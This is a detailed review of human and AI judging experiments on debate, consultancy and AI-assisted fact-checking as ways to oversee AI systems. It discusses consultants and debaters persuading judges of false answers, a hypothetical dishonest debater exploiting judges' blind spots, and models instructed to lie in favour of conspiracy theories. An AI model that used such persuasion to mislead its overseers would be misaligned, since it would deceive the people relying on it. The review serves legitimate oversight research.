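|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 | 20 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 38 | 23 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 56.0% | 35 | 52 |
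| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 44 | 33 |

Both groups became about seven points more accurate after debates. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher in debate than in consultancy, and sceptics' was 4.7 points higher. In the abstract, the researchers describe these differences as improvements and say that mainstream judges improved most. The mainstream figure is larger because consultants misled those judges more often, not because they learnt more from debates.

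Consultants defending a false answer persuaded mainstream judges in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. Consultants defending a true answer did about equally well with both groups, at 86% and 82%. People who distrust official advice may also be more suspicious of a confident AI system that cites sources, which would protect them when the system is wrong.

Across both groups, final accuracy was 10.1 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). If every session were independent, the plausible range for this advantage would be roughly 4 to 16 points overall, 6 to 24 for mainstream judges, and from 4 points in consultancy's favour to 14 in debate's for sceptics. The real ranges are probably wider, because each judge took part in several sessions. Debate's advantage did not differ significantly between the two groups in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges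 (p = 0.13).

The advantage seems to have been smaller for climate claims. The first version of the study tested human judges only on COVID-19. The abstract of the conference version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. Since the COVID-19 figure is 10, the climate figure is presumably about 4. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a test with as many sessions as the COVID-19 one. Detecting it reliably would take more than a thousand sessions in each format.

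### Correcting mistakes and avoiding new ones

Judges who started out wrong gave up their answer about as often in debate (45%) as in consultancy (46%). Debate's advantage came from judges who started out right, who abandoned the true answer in 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies.

This pattern makes the comparison sensitive to how often the consultant is wrong, which was slightly more than half the time. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a consultant who defended the true answer and 37% with one who defended the false answer. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant who was right 70% of the time would leave judges about as accurate as debate did:

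$$0.7 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.37 \approx 0.70.$$

An AI system that chose its own answer might well be right that often. In a study with AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found that debate lost its advantage in overall accuracy once the consultant could choose which answer to argue for.

The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected it. Judges switched to the true answer in 61.5% of debates when their initial confidence was 40 or below, 50.0% when it was moderate, and 33.3% when it was above 70. This pattern fits Irving and colleagues' worry that a judge's opinions might outweigh a sound argument. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the wrong answers held with high confidence, although the difference from debate could be due to chance.

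Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Judges would have scored 0.25 by always reporting 50%, and debate judges would have scored 0.21 by always reporting 70%. These comparisons are rough because some judges seem not to have used the scale for probabilities, where a judge who is only 30% sure of one of two answers should choose the other.

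Consultancy also made some mistakes harder to notice. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session gained 20.0 points of confidence with a consultant and 9.9 with debaters. Sceptics who were right throughout gained more confidence from debate (16.7 points) than from consultancy (10.4).

### Different judges in the two formats

Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, with 68 judges. They then chose 51 of these judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful, and they had already practised on an average of six or seven consultancies.

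Some of the ten-point advantage could come from how the debate judges were selected. They were only 1.8 points more accurate before hearing any argument, so they did not know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would have raised their final accuracy in either format. The researchers could have estimated the effect of selection by comparing the 51 judges' debates with the same people's consultancies.

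Selection cannot explain the seven-point rise within the debates, because the same judges answered before and after. However, no group of judges answered a second time after only thinking again, and rethinking alone may have raised the share of right answers in Parrish and colleagues' second study. There was also no group that read the sources without debaters, as people have done in studies of fact-checking, so it is unknown how much the arguments helped beyond the evidence alone.

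The seven-point gain is also small compared with the 28 points in Khan and colleagues' study, but judges here already knew something about the subject and had no evidence they could check. The two studies differ in so many other ways that the gap does not measure the value of checking quotations.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates, sometimes with a persona based on the background and beliefs of one of the human judges. It judged 78.5% of debates correctly when it had a persona that the debaters also knew, and 69.8% when it had none. The personas did not bring its verdicts on debates closer to those of the human judges. It agreed with them 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without.

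### How secure the right answers are

Careful readers can check the answer key for questions about a story, as Michael and colleagues' debaters did. The COVID-19 study has no comparable check, so it is unclear how many of the judges' apparent errors were errors in the key.

Many of the labels look secure. The claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients is false, and scientists did report promising early results for the drug molnupiravir. Other labels depend on how a vague phrase is read, such as "often" in the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women, or "only a minor role" in a claim about transmission by people without symptoms. The correct label may also change as research continues, although the researchers tried to exclude claims whose truth depended on the date.

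Random mistakes in the labels would make debate look less useful than it is. If a fraction $e$ of the labels were wrong, independently of the arguments, any difference in accuracy between formats would be multiplied by $1 - 2e$. With one label in ten wrong, a true advantage of 12.5 points would appear as 10.

Label errors that follow the accepted view would have the opposite effect. If most experts believed a false claim when the labels were written, the debater defending it would have more papers to cite and would probably win more often. The study would record these verdicts as correct.

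### Truth and the accepted view

The debater defending the accepted view may have had an advantage even when the labels were right. Misleading sources took more effort to find than accurate ones, which were plentiful. GPT-4o had also probably learnt in training to avoid medical misinformation, which could make it argue less forcefully for false claims. Michael and colleagues suspected a similar problem with GPT-4 in their debates.

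The consultancies give some evidence of this advantage. Judges who disagreed with the consultant changed sides in 75% of sessions when the consultant defended the true answer, compared with 51% when the consultant defended the false one. True answers were easier to argue for even without an opponent. Judges who were right at first may also have had better reasons for their answers, which would have made them harder to persuade.

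This advantage could account for part of debate's lead over consultancy. A judge who reads both a strong case and a weak one can choose the stronger, even if neither debater exposes an error in the other's. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment with an AI judge, this kind of comparison accounted for most of debate's advantage. Rahman and colleagues did not test two separate consultants, so their results cannot show how much the rebuttals added.

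The true side may have argued better because the evidence favoured it, in which case debate worked as its supporters hope. But GPT-4o may simply argue better for whatever most of its sources accept, and debate would then lead judges towards the accepted view even when it was wrong. Both explanations predict the same result when the accepted view is true, as it probably was for most of these claims. Only claims where good evidence has overturned what most sources say could distinguish them. A later study of unfamiliar science, which also measured judges' prior beliefs, partly avoided this problem because its judges had seldom heard an accepted view.

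## Free-form debate without sources on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that most judges knew little about and gave the debaters no sources to cite, unlike GPT-4o in the COVID-19 debates. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, argued both sides from what it had learnt in training. The judges had only the debaters' words and their own general knowledge, so this experiment comes closest, among those with human judges, to testing argument alone.

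Judges were right about 41.3% of claims before the debates and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). With a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

### A ban on supersonic flights

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, exoplanets and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built aircraft that can reach the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has done so reliably.

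One of the specific pairs concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false statement.

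The debates had three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 100 words each. In the published example, the debater defending the correct answer opens with Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and says that a ban in 1973 kept it off profitable routes across America. The debater defending the incorrect answer argues that no working supersonic airliner existed and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

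That argument depends on whether Concorde flew. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject it at once, but any other judge has a name and a date from one debater and a denial from the other. A careful judge might also notice that the ban came three years before Concorde entered service, so it is unclear what market the ban could have constrained. This reasonable objection to the true side's case could lead the judge to the wrong answer.

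### Sorting judges by their beliefs

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and analysed 507 judgements after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They told participants not to look anything up, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

Participants first chose between the two general statements. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true one "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". Participants then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate or consultancy, they answered again.

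The researchers wanted about half the judges in each condition to start with the wrong general belief, so they could see how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. If one group was too large, they randomly removed some of its responses. The debate condition was well balanced, but in consultancy 48 judges had the right general belief and 32 had the wrong one. Across the human experiments, a judge's general belief and first specific answer were both right or both wrong in about 67% of cases.

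The last two columns are counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Format and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
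| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |

### A low starting point

The p-value of .028 comes from comparing the 19 judges who changed to the true answer with the four who changed to the false one, and is adjusted for the number of tests in the study. It shows that judges improved, but not that they were more accurate than guessers or than judges who had a consultant. Carro and colleagues do not report either comparison for this group, but the counts in the table are enough to calculate both.

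After the debates, 53 of 92 judges were right. Their true accuracy plausibly lies between about 47% and 67%, so the result is not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18). Final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a plausible range from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's, but this difference could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). Giving the consultancy group the same mix of beliefs as the debate group would increase debate's lead to about 11 points, which could still easily be due to chance.

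The debate group improved so much partly because it started so low. The other four groups of human judges began between 50% and 52%, which suggests that the debate group's 41.3% was partly bad luck. Because of regression to the mean, a group that scores unusually low by chance tends to score closer to its normal level next time, even if nothing has helped it.

A quarter of the debate judges changed their answer. If they had switched regardless of which answer was true, a quarter of the 54 judges who started out wrong and a quarter of the 38 who started out right would have switched, and accuracy would have risen by about four points. It actually rose by 16. Of the judges who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

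Two other groups provide a better check because both started near 50% and answered again after reading the same kind of debate, before discussing it with anyone.

| Judges who read a debate | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Later discussed it with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
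| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Combining the groups gives a gain of ten points, with a plausible range of about 5 to 16. Final accuracy is now significantly above 50% (p ≈ 0.002). These calculations are also not in the paper, and they treat the judges as independent, although some read the same debate. The ten-point estimate is more reliable than the 16-point one because it uses more judges and a normal starting point. But debate's lead over consultancy remains uncertain (p ≈ 0.11), mainly because only 80 people judged consultancies.

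The title's claim that people correct their judgements through debate also needs some qualification. Consultancy corrected 41% of the judges who started out wrong, slightly more than debate did in the group that judged alone. Debate did better among judges who started out right, 11% of whom gave up the true answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. As with the COVID-19 claims, an opponent mainly kept judges from being talked out of a true answer.

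The comparison is not entirely fair to consultancy. The consultant and each debater had 100 words a turn, so debate judges read up to 600 words of argument and consultancy judges up to 300, although consultancy judges could ask questions.

### What judges can learn from argument alone

Even in the combined groups, judges chose the false answer after 41% of debates, compared with 12% in Khan and colleagues' debates, which used quotations. The judges and questions were too different for this gap to measure the value of quotations.

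As with the COVID-19 claims, judges could test some arguments better than others. Many people have heard of Concorde, so a debater who mentions it when arguing about supersonic flight may remind them of something they already know. Judges have much less relevant knowledge for other pairs of statements. One pair describes a project by the US Army and the University of Hawai'i as either 3D bioprinting to treat injured soldiers or 3D printing to manufacture more military equipment. Both are plausible, and only a source could show which project exists.

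The experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of names, dates and other details. A debater defending a true claim can supply real details, which may sound more convincing or be easier to recognise. If that is why judges improved, a debater better at inventing details could remove much of the gain.

Carro and colleagues also made the false side's task harder by requiring each debater to argue from the general statement on its side. The debater who defended the false account of American policy therefore had to deny that supersonic aircraft worked. Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and argued only about what the American government did. Carro and colleagues added the rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have interpreted their statements so loosely that both sides agreed. Claude may also have been worse at defending falsehoods,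 like the GPT models in earlier studies. For both reasons, people might do worse against a debater free to choose the most convincing lie. But they might do better if they could question the debaters, as Michael and colleagues' judges could.

The answer key is also uncertain. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, wrote the false ones themselves, and did not ask specialists to check either. One general statement labelled true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an organ.

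The judges had seldom heard the accepted view on these subjects, but Claude had probably learnt it in training. This study too therefore cannot show whether debate favours the truth or merely the accepted view.

### Applying a debate to a related question

In a separate test with 89 judges, Carro and colleagues changed the question after the debate. A judge who had read about American policy might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This should be easier if the debate had convinced the judge that supersonic airliners existed.

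Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. Judges answered 50.6% of the original questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the related questions afterwards. Carro and colleagues base their suggestion on this final accuracy, which was almost the same as that of judges who answered about the claim they had read about. However, the 58.4% is not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. Part of the rise may also be a difference in difficulty, because the before and after figures come from different questions.

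If the effect is real, the rule about general statements probably helped produce it. Every debate about supersonic aircraft had to address whether they existed, and a judge who learns the answer can resolve many related questions. Learning the outcome of one dispute about a document or a date would usually be less useful.

### Confidence after a debate

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58.2 to 67.9. An increase in a judge's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a consultant has helped.

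After debates, however, confident answers were right more often. Carro and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 61.3% in an analysis that combined judges who worked alone with those who later joined discussions. Accuracy was 74.0% for judges with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% for those with at least 85, though only 27.6% of verdicts met the stricter threshold.

Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others. The difference was not significant.

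### Three votes instead of one

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges would do better than one. Using existing verdicts, they put people who had judged the same debate separately into 72 groups of three and counted the majority answer as the group's verdict. Under weighted voting, more confident judges' votes counted for more.

| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after |
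|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were significant (p = .028), and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy human judges reached in the study. Since these are the same judges' answers counted differently, the result is not independent evidence that debate works.

Part of the larger gain follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

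$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.586$, the combined accuracy after debates, this gives 62.8%, close to the observed 62.5%. With $p = 0.485$, the accuracy before the debates, it gives 47.7%. Voting is more accurate than a single judge when judges are right more than half the time, and less accurate when they are right less than half the time. It therefore turns a ten-point gain for individuals into a 15-point gain for groups, without any judge learning more. The advantage of weighted voting over a simple majority is two groups out of 72, so it could easily be due to chance.

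Discussion was less useful than voting. Groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy did not change significantly, going from 54.3% to 57.1%, and confidence rose by five points.

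### Mixed results with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
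| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The last three judges are small open models, and the accuracy of two of them depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right in 67.7% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first, and in 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%.

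The researchers also tried to give AI judges prior beliefs, usually by stating the general belief in the judge's instructions. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one, which brought starting accuracy close to 50% for the five larger models. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%, and of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed overall. So the title's claim that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements is too broad.

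It is also unclear what this version measures. The judge's instructions were to answer from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may simply be following the first instruction.

### Blind spots and juries

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable when judges make systematic errors, because a debater can steer the argument towards points they get wrong. He proposes a partial remedy based on the principle that a voting group improves on its members only if they make different mistakes.

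Suppose people judge most arguments well but tend to think a few exceptions refute a claim about a majority. This mistake would affect their judgment on few ordinary questions. But a dishonest debater that has learnt about it in training can keep steering debates towards exceptions, and the judge will then make the mistake often.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the same difficulty mathematically. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One proposed rule lets Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, replace the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives any such set of errors. It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. An error rate of 1% on everyday questions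 offers little protection if trained debaters steer most disputes to that 1%.

Voudouris proposes having a human jury judge the debate. If three jurors each independently have a 20% chance of falling for a misleading argument, the majority falls for it about 10% of the time. But if the debater finds an argument that fools 60% of people, the majority of a three-person jury falls for it 65% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%. Voudouris warns that juries can amplify errors in this way when jurors share a bias, so adding jurors helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

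The human votes in Carro and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Weighted voting after the debate was right in 86.1% of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 44.4% of groups where most had started with the false one. Both kinds of group had improved with debate, but voting did not reliably correct a false belief that most members had started with.

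AI panels showed the danger more clearly. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven copies did not do significantly better than panels of three. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic profiles, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. They did not test voting by diverse panels.

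None of these experiments tested a debater that looked for the judges' blind spots. Claude defended fixed statements without knowing what the judges believed, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade them. The gain of about ten points was therefore measured with debaters that lacked such training, and a system trained on thousands of human verdicts could be considerably harder to judge.

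## Fact-checkers given source passages or AI explanations

Carro and colleagues' judges read arguments without any sources. Fact-checking experiments compare people who read source text about a claim with people who read an AI model's explanation of it. Unlike in a debate, usually nobody is trying to deceive the reader, but two of the experiments included a version close to a one-round debate.

### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

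Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people through Prolific and asked each to judge 20 claims true or false. The claims came from the FoolMeTwice collection, whose writers used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. Half were true, and checking any of them required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One example is the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons.

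Of five groups of 16 people, one saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, about 1,900 words in total. A third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) used the same paragraphs to judge whether the claim was true. A fourth saw the paragraphs and the explanation, and the last saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

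| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall accuracy | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% | – |

The second and third columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right answer, even for groups that did not see it. The explanation was right for 78% of claims, and the two approximate figures are calculated from that share.

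Passages and explanations improved accuracy by about the same amount, and explanations took less than half the time to use. With 16 people per group, however, the true difference in accuracy could plausibly be around seven points in either direction. Participants who read one explanation would have been slightly more accurate if they had always agreed with it.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time. This is over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Si and colleagues call the drop from the 49% scored without help significant, but an ordinary two-sided test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.1. The evidence for the 19-point gap between explanations and passages is somewhat stronger (p ≈ 0.03).

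Participants often said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. No software checked these quotations. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which they could notice without any source. For example, ChatGPT denied that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

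Participants who had both passages and an explanation spent as long on each claim as those with passages alone, and most said they relied on the passages. But they were right less often than the passages-only group when ChatGPT was wrong (43% compared with 54%), although the difference could be due to chance. They did better than that group when ChatGPT was right, so adding the explanation did not lower overall accuracy.

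### One explanation for each side

Giving people explanations for and against a claim amounts to a one-round free-form debate. ChatGPT had the Wikipedia passages, but the participants did not, and neither explanation was a reply to the other.

Showing people explanations for both sides, instead of a single explanation, raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right (p = 0.008). People with one explanation could simply accept it, whereas people with two had to choose, and ChatGPT could often make a convincing case for the false side.

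Whether the second explanation helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI system is right. If it is right with probability $q$, and accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same, two explanations are better than one when

$$0.73q + 0.56(1-q) > 0.87q + 0.35(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is below 0.6. By the same calculation, passages are better than one explanation when $q$ is below about 0.7. Both thresholds come from small groups and are only rough. They do fit the earlier finding that consultancy compares better with debate when the expert chooses its own answer.

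One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. The explanation for the claim repeated that he ranks third, the one against it put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Some participants chose the wrong side. With a verified quote, they could have seen which number was in the article.

ChatGPT was also bad at arguing for false conclusions, as other GPT models were in the debate experiments. It sometimes called a claim true when asked to argue against it, and participants often based their answer on the agreement between the two sides.

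### Quotations without the AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the same problem at Google DeepMind with a better fact-checking model and genuine quotations. People recruited through Prolific rated the accuracy of sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given users. The fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations that software had matched to the search results, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict. Raters could search the web themselves, with or without the model's help.

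The model was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But it was correct on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Jain and colleagues used these harder sentences to compare nine kinds of help with no help, with about 72 people in each of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
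|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Only the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with nine kinds of help, one such result could be due to chance. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger. When the model was wrong, adding its reasoning and verdict roughly halved the odds of a correct rating (p < 0.001).

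Showing raters the model's confidence did not prevent over-reliance, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. When the model was wrong, the odds of a correct rating still fell by 47% if raters saw the full output with the confidence score, and by 30% if they saw only the verdict and the score. A bonus for accuracy worth an hour's pay did not prevent it either.

When the model reached the wrong verdict on a sentence, the quotations in its output did no measurable harm. The model had not chosen them to deceive anyone, and some may have pointed to the right answer. A debater assigned the false answer would have a reason to leave such quotations out.

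The version with two opposite verdicts was a quote-backed debate with one turn per side. Raters who saw it showed no over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than raters without help, even when the model's usual verdict was right. They were also 8.4 points less accurate than raters who saw only search results and quotations (p = 0.003). Khan and colleagues' AI judge likewise did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

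However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arguments. Raters in the debate group saw quotations chosen for both verdicts and at least twice as much text as any other group, so many of them may have stopped reading partway through. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for an assigned side. A fairer test would add a group that sees the quotations from both outputs without the reasoning.

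Quotations also stopped making a significant difference as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences without help, and the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Quotations may therefore help new judges more than experienced ones, at least when both can search the web as an alternative, unlike judges who cannot see the source.

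Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by accepting the model's verdict when it was confident and taking a majority vote of human raters otherwise. When the raters had quotations to help them, this method was 91.3% accurate overall, better than the model alone. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points from combining human and AI judgements. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, which left little room for improvement.

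### Explanations with the evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people over-relied on the AI less when they could easily open the evidence. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, with an AI model's verdict, its confidence and two documents they could open with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation. The model was right about half the claims.

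In early trials, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, participants instead chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

| Group | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
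| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used a wrong verdict, though the experiment could have missed an increase of up to about 12 points. People opened fewer documents because of the explanations. Evidence that people can check is less useful if fluent prose discourages them from looking at it, which is one reason to put a short quotation beside each claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

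The results do not contradict those of Si and colleagues, because the tasks were different. Participants could reject a wrong verdict more easily because they could choose more research instead of saying whether the claim was true. Every group also had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how the explanations would have worked alone. Participants could not see who had published the documents, and some took statistics as a sign of reliability. A debater could exploit this by choosing passages full of numbers.

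### When the AI tries to mislead

In most of these experiments, a neutral program or a model meant to be helpful chose the evidence, so they are weaker evidence about how people use quotations picked by an advocate. Excerpts chosen by advocates did help judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, but those judges saw excerpts from both sides and could open the story.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested AI models that did try to mislead people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie and gave them no opponent. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated the model promoting the conspiracy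 as more informative.

Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for it. This suggests that a reply can undo some of the effect of misleading arguments, but the corrections came after the conversation, when the model could not dispute them as it could in a debate.

### Supported by a quotation and still false

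Even a verified quote can support a false answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model called GopherCite to answer questions and support each answer with a passage from a web page. The software forced the model to copy the passage exactly. Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The best versions met both conditions on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

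The researchers then tested GopherCite on questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), the set of 817 questions about common misconceptions that Kenton and colleagues also drew on. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were false even though raters accepted their quotations as support. The original model, which gave no quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time, although its answers were less often informative.

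When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were genuine. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were false but still considered them supported. The figures therefore show how easily an answer about the real world can be supported but false, not how often quotations deceived people. This problem hardly arises in a debate about a short story, because the story itself determines what is true.

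GopherCite had little chance of finding a better quotation, because few pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Other true negative claims, such as that no American president was ever an AI researcher, are also hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues suggest that debate could help, because a judge could accept such a claim if an opponent failed to name an exception. An opponent could also answer a quotation from one favourable study by quoting others that failed to reproduce its result.

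Some claims would remain difficult to judge even with an opponent. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Even if both debaters quoted as many articles as the limit allowed, the judge still would not know the percentage.
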